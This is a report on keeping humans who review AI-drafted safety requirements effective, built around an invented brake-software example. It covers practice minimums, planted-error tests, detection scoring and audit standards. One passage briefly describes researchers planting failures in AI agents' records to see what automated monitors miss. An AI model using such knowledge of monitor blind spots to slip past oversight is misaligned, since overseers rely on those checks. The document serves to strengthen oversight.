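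For the brake company, suppose a period is three months and the engineers must be able to find 70% of the errors without automated help, with a false alarm rate of 3%. If the basic evidence is again worth 0.25, they must start with a detection rate of 82%. If they start at 70%, their detection rate will fall to 58% by the fourth round, and they will catch about 17 of 30 errors instead of 21.

The organisation needs a smaller reserve if trainees will qualify during the gap, outside experts can step in, or reviewing by hand keeps people in practice. It can also stop releasing work until the checker is back. The 10% loss is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured how quickly requirements reviewers lose their skill.

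### Minimum practice for operators, pilots and reviewers

Some regulators already bar people from safety-critical work unless they have done it recently. *Licenses*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires an operator at a nuclear power reactor to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to stay active. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant, before returning. Every year, operators must also pass an operating test and practise handling events such as a loss of coolant, on a simulator if necessary.

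*Pilot qualification*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Those who haven't must make three with a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. These can also be done in a simulator.

A study of 126 airline pilots, cited by Gan and Gan, supports the emphasis on recent practice. Recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well the pilots flew a precise approach by hand. But a minimum is useful only if it covers the skill that is fading, and the landing rule doesn't set how much of each landing a pilot must fly by hand. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, but three years later a government auditor found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine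 how often they did.

Gan and Gan suggest that reviewers could be required to do a minimum amount of unaided checking and take regular tests on work whose errors are already known. Anyone who falls short could return under supervision. The minimum would depend on the detection rate the organisation needs rather than on hours, so reviewers whose test results fall would need more practice regardless of how many hours they had done.

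The brake engineers should probably write requirements as well as check them, because they learned what to look for by writing them. Each quarter, every engineer could write the 25 or so requirements for one function without the model and compare them with the model's version. They could also review one draft without automated checks. If the writing takes 15 hours and the review takes 3, practice would take the three engineers a total of 54 hours a quarter, or about 7% of their review time. Some exercises should involve rare faults from older cars, such as a frozen sensor, just as reactor operators rehearse accidents they will probably never see.

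The company would have to make sure that people do these exercises without AI. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, which had clearer warnings, about 25% still did. These programmers were paid crowdworkers, and engineers with a professional interest in keeping their skills may be more honest. But engineers also have deadlines, and the model would finish the exercise in a minute.

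### Authority and incentives

A skilled reviewer also needs the power to stop a bad requirement. Gan and Gan note that the European Union's AI Act requires organisations using high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't specify how to maintain that competence. A model that only drafts brake requirements may not count as high-risk under the Act, but its reviewers still need competence, training and authority.

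To give reviewers authority, the brake company should first make one named engineer responsible for reviewing each requirement. That engineer should be able to reject the requirement without the project manager's agreement. A manager who disagrees could appeal to someone outside the project, but shouldn't be able to pass the requirement to a more agreeable reviewer, because that would let the manager get around the engineer's objection.

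The company should also protect the engineers' 20 hours a week for review, because other work will easily fill them. If a project manager borrows a reviewer for an urgent design problem, the company should postpone the review deadline by the number of hours the reviewer was away.

Managers also shouldn't penalise engineers for delays caused by proper checks. If an engineer's appraisal depends on how many requirements they sign, they have a reason to approve doubtful ones. A bonus for each error found would instead reward them for marking sound requirements as wrong. It would be better to judge engineers by how well they review work with known errors, and to report delays as a shortage of review capacity.

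The company has incentives too, and they may be worse than those in Gan and Gan's main example. A brake supplier bears only part of the harm from a crash, because much of it falls on the people in the car. In a version of the model with a checker of intermediate quality, an organisation that bears all the harm keeps a skill of 2.46 and detects 50% of errors when the checker first fails, while one that bears only 30% of the harm keeps a skill of 0.57 and detects 23%.

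### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte put its name to an AI-assisted report that cited three academic works that don't exist and contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers.

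The report Deloitte delivered in July contained these errors. A welfare academic then raised concerns with a journalist, whose enquiry appears in emails released by DEWR. The academic presumably knew the literature well enough to notice something was wrong. Deloitte corrected the report and sent the department a letter of apology (Deloitte, 2025). It also agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025).

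DEWR's web page for its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) described the changes to the report as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Tadros and Karp found more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes, and a rewritten reference list. Even after the public embarrassment, the first corrected version still contained errors, and DEWR replaced it in February 2026.

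The refund and the apology dealt with a single report. Neither gives the next consultant more time to look up sources or the power to hold back a report that is due. A change to the process would do more. For example, one company in Chen and Stratton's interviews began to require a senior engineer's approval after its outages. A consultancy could use a program to look up every cited work in a library catalogue, and have someone other than the author open each source to check whether it supports the claim. The program would catch an invented book, but only a person who reads the judgment is likely to notice a quotation taken out of context.

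### When accountability only moves the blame

Making someone accountable for a review doesn't give them the means to do it. Suppose the brake company has its engineers sign 1,000 requirements a week, at 3.6 minutes each, and one engineer approves the requirement that omits the frozen sensor. After an accident, investigators find that engineer's name on the approval. The company has saved 40 hours of review a week, and it can blame the engineer for not following its review procedure, although nobody could have followed it in the time available.

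Letting a company shift responsibility to individual reviewers could also make later reviews worse. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation keeps less skill when it bears less of the harm. The company would have less reason to pay for reviewers' practice, and the next engineer would be more likely to miss an error.

Named responsibility is still useful despite the objection. An engineer who knows their name will be on a requirement has a reason to refuse to sign it, and colleagues know whom to ask when they find a problem later. But this helps only if the engineer can refuse without damaging their career. What happened to the last person who held up a release is probably a better guide to whether they can than the written policy.

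Holding the company fully responsible would improve its incentives, but wouldn't be enough on its own. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the organisation whose detection rate fell to 21.5% was already paying for all the harm it caused, but it had no minimum standard to meet, so it let its reviewers' skill decline. A company needs a minimum standard for its reviewers' unaided performance as well as someone to hold responsible.

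The brake company could divide responsibility according to what each person controls. The engineer signs for having checked a requirement against the specification and the hazard analysis, and the manager signs for having provided the hours, training and practice the check needs. If the review needs 100 hours and the manager provides 60, the company records the missing 40 under the manager's name before anyone releases the requirements.

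## Testing reviewers with planted errors and repeat reviews

When reviewers report no errors, the work may be correct or the reviewers may not have read it, and the signed record looks the same either way. A company that sets a minimum standard for its reviewers therefore needs to measure how many errors they catch. The most direct method is to plant errors in verified work and see whether the reviewers find them.

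Outside research studies, hardly anyone seems to test people who check AI output in this way. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, describe how their organisation, Apollo Research, planted failures in records of AI agents' work to see what automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI would miss. They say that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. By contrast, clinical laboratories in the US must process samples whose known results are withheld from them alongside those of real patients, or face sanctions.

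### Running a planted-error programme

The brake company first decides which kinds of error its engineers most need to catch. It can take these from the hazard analysis. For example, if a late release of brake pressure could cause a crash, a wrong release time is worth planting. Because the hazard analysis may have gaps, the company should add errors engineers discovered late in earlier projects and errors the language model has made. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest replaying an organisation's own near misses as well as inventing failures.

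Someone outside the review team then writes the errors into requirements that engineers have already verified. The three engineers divide the draft between them, so when one has checked a requirement and another has confirmed it, the third still hasn't seen it. Each planted error changes one thing, such as 50 milliseconds to 500, or removes the condition about a frozen sensor. The company also leaves some verified requirements unaltered to count false alarms. It can't count them in a fresh AI draft, because a reviewer who marks an unaltered requirement there may have found a real error.

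A second person has to confirm that each planted change really is an error. Removing the frozen-sensor condition, for example, does no harm if another requirement covers it. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had the same problem in *EduPanel*, where they altered 34 AI-generated scores for teaching videos to see whether 12 experts would notice. They had to discard 8 of the 34 because the experts disagreed about the right score or nobody could have found the error from the video alone.

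The company lists every planted error in a sealed register, with the requirement's number, the correct wording, the altered wording and the kind of error. The quality manager, who does not work on the project, keeps the register and scores the results. The engineers know that the programme exists but not which requirements it affects. A planted error counts as a hit only if the engineer identified that specific error. Sending the requirement back over its wording does not count, because that would have left the 500 milliseconds in place.

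As soon as an engineer has made a decision about a requirement with a planted error, the review software restores the correct wording, and the engineer reads the requirement again. Before each release, a program compares all the requirements with the register and blocks the release if any altered wording remains.

The company should also decide in advance what it will do about a bad result. Suppose the engineers catch 9 of 10 wrong time limits but only 4 of 10 omissions. The company could give them more time or a better checklist, since telling them to try harder is unlikely to help. It could also have someone else check the requirements they recently approved for omissions. It would have to withdraw any claim that assumed a higher detection rate, including a claim of TD1 for the language model.

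### Scoring hits and false alarms

To score hits and false alarms together, Gan and Gan recommend the standard measure from signal detection theory, sensitivity or d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of planted errors the reviewer catches. The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer with 50% hits and 5% false alarms therefore has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. This is the distance between the two bell curves in the earlier calculation.

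| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake engineers (invented) | 70% | 3% | 2.41 |
| Gan and Gan's illustration | 50% | 5% | 1.645 |
| Experts checking AI scores for videos | 44% | 10% | 1.13 |
| Programmers judging AI-written assertions | 49% | 26% | 0.62 |
| Tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment caught a slightly larger share of errors than Dong and colleagues' experts, but they also rejected correct work more than twice as often, so their d′ was about half as large. Hit rates alone would make the programmers look better, though the tasks differ too much to say which group was more skilled.

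A test of reasonable size measures a reviewer's ability only roughly. If a reviewer scores a d′ of 1.645 on 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, the standard error is about 0.25, so the true value could plausibly be from 1.16 to 2.13. At a false alarm rate of 5%, that range corresponds to detection rates from roughly 30% to 70%.

Adding clean cases improves the estimate more than adding faulty ones, because 100 clean cases produce only about five false alarms. Gan and Gan calculate that 400 clean cases would cut the standard error to 0.16. By the same formula, 400 faulty cases and 100 clean ones would cut it only to 0.22.

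At 6 minutes per requirement, an engineer needs 20 hours to review 200 test cases, a full week of review time. Spread over a year, that is about 2% of the engineer's reviewing, so the company can fit it in if it plans ahead.

### How many plants are enough

Suppose an engineer catches every plant. If the engineer's true miss rate is p, the chance of catching n plants in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, the company looks for the p that makes this chance 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is approximately

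highest plausible miss rate = 3 ÷ n

Catching all of 30 planted errors therefore shows that the miss rate is below about 10%, and catching all of 300 shows that it is below about 1%. Tan's figure of 299 error-free items for calibrated acceptance comes from the same arithmetic.

This test is hard to pass. An engineer whose true catch rate is 95% has only about a one-in-five chance of catching 30 planted errors in a row. An engineer who misses one needs a test of about 46 planted errors to support the same claim. The company has to set the number beforehand, because if it keeps adding errors after each miss until the figures look good, a mediocre reviewer has more chances to pass by luck.

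The rule also assumes that the planted errors are independent. Thirty wrong time limits in one function count as little more than one trial, because an engineer who opens the right page of the specification will probably catch them all. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports that correcting for this kind of clustering overturned its own planted-defect result in AI code review.

Thirty planted errors divided among three engineers measure the team's average miss rate, but they are too few to measure any one engineer's well. If most of the 30 are wrong numbers, catching them all doesn't show that the engineers miss fewer than 10% of omissions. To test each engineer on both incorrect and incomplete requirements, the company needs 30 planted errors of each type per engineer, or 180 in total, which take 18 hours to review.

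### Projected weapons in airport X-rays

Many airports test their baggage screeners every day with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it projected one. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the projection.

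In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system projected images of weapons into 2.9% of bags, close to the share of brake requirements that are wrong. To test whether the screeners' scores were valid, the researchers compared them with results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

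Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests. The odds of catching a real item rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's projection score. Airports can therefore use projection scores to tell stronger screeners from weaker ones. But screeners found projected weapons more often than real ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean someone would catch 90% of real weapons. One reason may be that many projections look artificial. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners considered about a third of them unrealistic.

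About 100 projections per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than chance. That is adequate for comparing groups. For decisions that affect one person, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 projections. The scores also became less useful because most screeners soon scored close to the maximum. Screeners may have improved or learned to recognise the stored images.

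The study doesn't show whether projection makes screeners better at finding real weapons, because it had no comparison group working without projection. It also had no usable data on false alarms. Laboratory evidence is somewhat encouraging. In 2007 experiments on rare targets, Wolfe and colleagues found that after brief periods of frequent targets with full feedback, people remained willing to report targets when these became rare again.

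If the brake company planted errors at the airport's rate, an engineer who checks 200 requirements a week would see about 6 planted errors a week and would need four months to see 100.

### Rereading a random sample

Planted errors can help the company estimate how many real errors a draft contained, which it can't do from its review records alone. If the engineers confirmed 21 real errors and caught 70% of the planted ones, and both kinds were equally hard to find, the draft contained about 30 real errors (21 ÷ 0.7). But if the planted errors were easier to find and the engineers caught 90% of them, the company would estimate only about 23 instead of 30.

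Repeat review avoids this difficulty by using real errors. A second engineer rereads a random sample of approved requirements, with plenty of time for each. The sample must be random because the error rate among requirements picked as suspicious is a poor guide to the rate among the others. Reid and colleagues recommend using this method to establish the right answers for past cases, then comparing those answers with what reviewers decided under their normal workload.

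Real errors are scarce. In the original example, 9 errors remain among 950 approved requirements. A random sample of 100 takes 10 hours to reread and has a 37% chance of containing no errors. Even if the second engineer never misses anything and finds no errors in the sample, 3% of the approved requirements, or about 28, could still be wrong. Jarmak gives a similar example in which a natural sample of 100 items contains only 2 defects, so one miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

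Repeat reviews become more informative as they accumulate. The second engineer can reread 40 approved requirements a week in 4 hours. If later drafts are similar, these samples will contain about 19 errors over 50 weeks, though the engineer will miss some of them. The errors the engineer finds are also realistic ones to plant in later tests.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Capture-recapture uses two separate readings of the same draft to estimate how many errors neither reviewer found. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check how many fish in the next catch are marked. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's use in software inspection to work by Eick and colleagues in 1992.

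Suppose two brake engineers read the whole draft without seeing each other's marks. One finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, with 12 in common. The first engineer found 12 of the second engineer's 15, or 80%. If the first engineer also found 80% of all the errors, the total is

20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25

Together the reviewers found 23 different errors, so about 2 remain. Chapman's version of the formula, meant for small numbers, adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which gives an estimated total of 24.8 errors.

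The estimate is too low if the engineers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose the draft contains 30 errors, and 5 of these are omissions that neither engineer can recognise because the hazard analysis doesn't mention the failures involved. The calculation leaves out those 5 and still gives 25, so 7 errors remain instead of 2. Contact between the engineers also makes the estimate too low. If the second engineer sees some of the first one's marks and the overlap rises from 12 to 14, the estimated total falls to 21.4. The engineers have now found 21 errors between them, so they appear to be almost finished.

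Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that capture-recapture underestimates the number of remaining faults because software work doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions. They proposed a correction based on experience from earlier inspections.

The estimate can also be too high. If one engineer concentrates on numbers and the other on omissions, they will find few of the same errors, and an overlap of 3 would put the estimated total at 100. False alarms also raise the estimate, because two engineers seldom make the same mistaken objection. The company therefore has to settle every disputed mark before counting.

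*Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says a suitable estimate needs at least four inspectors, and the brake company has only two. With two, the method is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If both engineers looked for the same things and found only 5 errors in common, the estimated total would be 60, and the draft would clearly need more work. An estimate of 2 remaining errors, however, would be weak evidence that the draft is ready.

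### How plants can mislead

Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. If nobody at the company has thought of a frozen sensor, the engineers can catch every planted error and still approve the requirement that omits it. Omissions should probably make up a disproportionate share of the planted errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and the 7 errors that every reviewer missed were all omissions.

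Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), another test of AI reviewers, used a language model to write contradictions into research papers. Human raters read 50 of these contradictions and judged that 34% didn't fit coherently with the sentences around them.

The brake company can look for this problem by comparing how often its engineers miss planted errors with how often they miss the model's own errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes the ratio of the two as a measure of a checker's independence from the AI. If the engineers miss 20% of the planted errors but 40% of the model's own, the ratio is 2. Either the planted errors are too easy to spot, or the engineers find the model's own errors more plausible. Ghanem has not tested the measure on human reviewers, but the company could calculate it from old drafts that it has since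 checked thoroughly.

Planting errors also makes errors more common in the draft, which can raise the detection rate by itself. If the company adds 27 planted errors to the better model's draft, which has only 3 errors of its own, the engineers' detection rate could rise from 33% back to 70%. If the company ran this test for one month and then stopped, it would assume for the rest of the year that its engineers were catching errors at about twice their real rate.

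Planting errors all year would avoid this, and the engineers might catch 2 of the 3 real errors instead of 1, though with more false alarms. Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests with planted errors probably overstate how well reviewers detect real ones, because reviewers act differently when they suspect a test. Planting errors all year gives reviewers less reason to be unusually careful than an annual test does.

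The worst outcome would be a car with a planted error in its brake software. Three engineers who each see 6 planted errors a week see about 900 a year, so even if the company removed 99.9% of them, about one a year would remain in the requirements. The company should keep the altered requirements in a separate review copy that programmers can't open, as well as running the automatic comparison before release.

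Airports have found that screeners whose only experience of weapons is projected images may assume a bag is safe when the system reports that it projected nothing. An engineer might likewise drop a genuine concern after learning that it wasn't a planted error. The review software should send every mark that doesn't match a planted error to someone who will investigate it.

Secret tests can also damage trust. Engineers who think their managers are trying to trick them may warn each other about plants or focus on spotting them. The company should announce the programme, show engineers their own results first, and replace old plants regularly. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, but when each person is tested with only a handful of plants, a low monthly score may be due to chance. The brake company would do better to treat a low score as a reason to examine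 the engineer's workload, checklist and training.

### Review time, comments and rejections

Most companies already have figures about their reviewers that are easier to collect than results from planted errors. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking how long reviewers spend on each item, how many they approve per hour and how often they overrule the AI, as well as how many planted errors they catch. The first three measures can show when items were approved without a proper review. If a full check takes 6 minutes, an engineer who approves 60 requirements in an hour can have fully checked at most 10 of them.

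A normal figure is much less informative. Reviewers can spend longer without reading more thoroughly, as Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking study suggests. Counting comments per item gives a remark about a comma the same weight as one about a frozen sensor. If managers set a target for comments, reviewers will probably make more trivial ones.

The rejection rate is more useful if the company knows how often the AI is wrong. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrules a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing, even if the documented process calls it review. If validation shows that the model gets 3% of its requirements wrong, but the engineers reject only 0.5%, they are catching at most a sixth of the errors. A rejection rate of 3% would look better, but those rejections could all be false alarms.

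A drop in rejections after a change of model is also hard to interpret. When the brake company switched to the better model, the number of requirements its engineers marked fell from 50 to about 3. The number could also have fallen because the engineers had almost stopped reading, and the company would need planted errors or a repeat review to tell whether they had.

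## What auditors ask for and what review records prove

An auditor finds 1,000 requirements in the brake company's review file, each with an engineer's name and a time of approval. These entries prove that an authorized person accepted each requirement, but not that the requirements are correct.

US financial auditors face the same problem when a manager signs to confirm a review of the accounts. In *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of US listed companies, warned that a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works. They also told auditors not to infer that a control works from finding no errors in the accounts. Similarly, two years without complaints about the brakes wouldn't show that the engineers catch errors, because a sensor may not have frozen at a dangerous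 moment yet.

### Design and operation

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing a company's financial controls, has auditors test a control's design separately from its operation. A control is well designed if competent people carrying it out as prescribed would catch the errors that matter. It operates effectively if it is actually carried out that way by people with the necessary competence and authority.

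A brake review can fail in its design or in how engineers carry it out. If the procedure only tells engineers to compare each sentence of the draft with the specification, it is badly designed for finding omissions, even if they follow it faithfully. A better design requires engineers to list the conditions they expect the draft to cover before they open it, but this achieves little if they read the draft first and write the list afterwards.

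The standard also ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence they usually produce. Asking people about the control produces the least, followed by watching them perform it, inspecting documents and finally repeating the control. Asking is never enough on its own. At the brake company, the auditor or an engineer working for the auditor would repeat the control by reviewing some of the requirements again and comparing the results with the original decisions. Watching is less useful here than for many controls, because engineers will probably open the specification every time if an auditor is watching.

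Auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. One afternoon of hurried approvals can weaken the case that a review works much more than one careful afternoon can strengthen it.

### Six claims and the records behind them

A company whose safety case relies on human review has to support six claims. For each claim, there is a record that would help support it and a weaker record that is easier to produce.

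| Claim | Record that supports it | Weaker record |
|---|---|---|
| Every AI-drafted item reaches review | The model's output log, matched with the review system and the released set | A list of completed reviews |
| Reviewers are competent | Recent results from unaided work with known errors | Job titles and training certificates |
| They have enough time | Hours worked and times for each item, compared with the volume | A procedure that prescribes 6 minutes |
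| They are independent enough | Separate findings, saved before anyone compares them | Two signatures |
| They find the errors that matter | Hits and false alarms for each kind of planted error, and repeat reviews | The number of errors found |
| Failures lead to action | A missed error, traced to rechecked work, a changed process and a new test | A closed ticket reminding reviewers to take care |

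The auditor should start from the released requirements and look for the review of each one, because a list of completed reviews omits any requirement that nobody reviewed. It also helps to check the model's log against the review system. If the log contains 1,012 requirements and the review system contains 1,000, the other 12 may be duplicates, or someone may have pasted them straight into the released set. The company can't log a chatbot that an engineer uses on a private account, so it is safer to treat every requirement of unknown origin as AI-drafted.

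The approval also has to apply to the exact wording the company released. If someone edits a requirement after the engineer signs it, the signature doesn't cover the edited version.

Review records can more easily disprove than prove that two engineers reviewed the work independently, and the same is true of how long they spent on it. If the second engineer's comments repeat the first engineer's wording, one probably copied from the other.

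The six claims depend on each other. Engineers who catch 90% of planted errors with 6 minutes per requirement may catch far fewer with 3.6 minutes, so the company should record the conditions behind each detection rate, including the time per item, the kinds of error and the model version. AS 2201 lists changes in volume and key staff among the factors that affect the risk of a control failing. It also generally treats an automated control as less risky than one that relies on an individual, if the IT controls around it work.

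Old test results need updating. PCAOB staff criticised auditors who tested highly subjective controls three to six months before the end of the year and then only asked whether anything had changed. A brake company that replaces its language model halfway through the year should test its reviewers again, rather than rely on a form where the team leader ticks "no change to the review process".

The auditor can test the last claim by following one missed error. Suppose a test engineer discovers that a requirement doesn't cover a frozen sensor. The auditor finds out who approved the requirement, whether anyone then reread the other sensor requirements, whether the checklist now mentions frozen signals, and whether reviewers now catch more planted errors of the same kind. If the company has recorded no missed errors in a year, its reporting probably doesn't work.

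### Records that someone else can check

Tan points out that sending everything to a human reviewer doesn't by itself record what the reviewer checked, or against which specification. A good record has enough detail for someone else to repeat the check. For the wheel-lock requirement, it might show that the engineer opened line 212 of the specification, entered 50 milliseconds, saw that the draft had 500 and rejected it. An auditor can repeat that check, but can't repeat one recorded only as "approved, 10:14".

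The record should also include the model's version, the prompt, the documents the model received and every later edit. Otherwise, if the company discovers that one version of the model tends to get time limits wrong, it can't find the other affected requirements.

The review software should save these details as the engineers work. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed people in the car industry about the standard for AI inside vehicles for their master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026). Some knew the standard, but there were few formal arrangements for following it. According to the thesis, car companies often check compliance in retrospect. This is particularly bad for review records, because an engineer who fills in the reasons for an approval three months later has to guess what they were.

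### How financial auditors test a review

PCAOB staff give an example that applies fairly well to engineering. A company has four branches. Every month, each branch's financial controller compares the branch's expenses with last year's figures and the forecast, investigates any difference above a set threshold, and discusses the results with the chief financial officer.

The auditor first judges whether last year's figures and the forecast are a sensible basis for comparison, and whether the threshold is low enough to expose a serious error. For selected months, the auditor obtains the information the controller used, repeats the analysis and compares the findings. The auditor also looks at what the controller and the chief financial officer discussed, and whether they corrected anything.

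The staff use "precision" to mean how finely a review can detect errors. Reviewing each branch is normally more precise than reviewing the whole company, and a lower threshold for investigating differences makes a review more precise. Precision also depends on the kind of error. A control that finds mistakes in the amounts customers owe may be poor at finding mistakes in the value of overdue debts. Similarly, an engineer who compares every number with the specification reviews time limits precisely but not missing conditions. A manager who reads a one-page summary of all 1,000 requirements reviews both imprecisely.

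Professional auditors often fail to test reviews this thoroughly. PCAOB's *Observations From 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012) lists insufficient testing of management reviews among the most widespread failings in audits of internal control. Protiviti's *PCAOB Issues Staff Update and Preview of 2019 Inspection Observations* reports that inspectors were still finding auditors who hadn't sufficiently evaluated whether such reviews were precise enough. A safety assessor with less explicit rules could easily make the same mistake.

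Financial audits also tolerate more error than a brake assessment should. Auditors look for errors large enough to matter to the accounts as a whole, and they can count a control as effective even if people sometimes deviate from it. In a brake controller, one missing condition can kill someone. Repeating the review also has a weakness in safety work, because an auditor who has never come across a frozen sensor may overlook the same omission the engineer did.

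### Independence in car and aircraft audits

Part 2 of ISO 26262 has its own checks on a company's safety work, called confirmation measures. They consist of reviews of important documents such as the hazard analysis, an audit of the company's processes and an assessment of the product's functional safety. The standard sets how independent the person doing each check has to be:

| Level | Who does the check |
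|---|---|
| I0 | The check is recommended, and someone other than the author should do it |
| I1 | Someone other than the author must do it |
| I2 | Someone from outside the team, with a different direct manager, must do it |
| I3 | Someone independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product must do it |

For an ASIL D brake controller, both the audit and the assessment require I3 independence. The three engineers' review of the requirements is ordinary verification, so the independence levels apply to the people who later examine that review.

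The levels protect an assessor from pressure. A project manager who wants to start production can't easily overrule an I3 assessor. But an assessor from another department who relies on the same incomplete hazard analysis may still miss the frozen sensor.

Under DO-178C, reviewers of an aircraft's high-level software requirements check, among other things, whether each one complies with the system requirements and is accurate, consistent, verifiable and traceable to its source. For the two most critical levels of software, someone other than the developer has to check compliance, accuracy, consistency and the correctness of any algorithms. If a language model drafted the requirement, letting the engineer who prompted it be the independent reviewer would defeat the purpose of this rule, even if the company argues that the engineer is not the developer. The engineer chose the prompt and the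 source documents, and may repeat the same mistake when reviewing the requirement.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C through Advisory Circular 20-115D. Tan notes that the circular also recognises the companion standard on tool qualification. FAA specialists can examine a project at up to four stages: planning, development, verification and final certification. They sample the developer's records and trace individual requirements to the code and tests. This is a good way to find a requirement that nobody implemented or a review that nobody finished. Tracing can also expose an omission if the system requirements mention frozen sensors and no software requirement covers them.

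Neither standard requires a company to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, but an assessor can ask for that evidence. Under ISO 26262, the assessor has good reason to ask if the company uses the review to claim TD1, the highest rating for catching a tool's errors.

### Medicines and nuclear power

European medicines inspectors have drafted a rule that would let a company test an AI model less if a person will check its output. The company would then have to keep records of the checking and monitor the person's training and consistent performance, as it would for any other manual process. Depending on the risk, the person might have to check every output. The European Commission opened a consultation on the draft, a new AI section of its manufacturing rules called Annex 22, on 7 July 2025, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*.

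Carmakers make the same trade under clause 11 of ISO 26262, but the draft adds an explicit condition. A brake company that followed the draft would have to show that its three engineers perform consistently before using their review as a reason to test the model less.

The draft is stricter about language models. It bars generative AI from critical uses and, according to *Annex 22* (2025) on the medicines manufacturing blog cgmptrend, allows it only for non-critical work with strong human involvement. That restriction may change. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported about 1,300 public comments and expected a final document by the end of the year. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the agency was reassessing the ban and arranged a workshop on it for 30 June and 1 July. IntuitionLabs' guide *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), last updated on 19 October, still treats the text as a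 consultation draft.

Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that lifting the ban may make little difference, because the draft also calls for companies to prove that their test data are independent of the training data. That is hard when nobody outside the developer knows what a language model was trained on.

The same consultation covers Annex 11, on computerised systems. GMP Publishing reports that the revision strengthens the rules for audit trails and electronic signatures. Better audit trails make it harder to alter a record, but an engineer can still approve a requirement without reading it.

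The UK's nuclear regulator commissioned *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) from Adelard, a safety consultancy. The report is mostly about AI in operating plants. Adelard warns that putting a person in the loop may not be enough, because supervision works only if the person can recognise when to intervene and then bring the system to a safe state. Someone reviewing a document can easily do the second by refusing to release it, but recognising the error is hard.

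Adelard also observes that organisations often include a person as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for problems they couldn't easily have spotted. An auditor can look for signs of this in the review procedure. If it describes the engineer's responsibilities in detail but contains nothing about hours, training or the right to stop a release, its main purpose may be to protect the company.

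UK nuclear regulation already expects the case for a computer-based system to have two parts: evidence that the developers worked well, and an independent, thorough assessment of whether the system is fit for purpose. By that logic, the brake engineers' own review belongs to the first part, and the company would still need someone outside the project to do the testing.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose competent overseers with enough authority and give them the necessary support. The organisations must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least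 six months if they control those logs.

Neither article sets a detection rate or requires anyone to measure one. Article 14 is most specific about checks on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives employment and education as examples of Annex III uses, and says the 2028 date applies to products in Section A of Annex I. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late.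 By October 2026, only one had appeared, on quality management.

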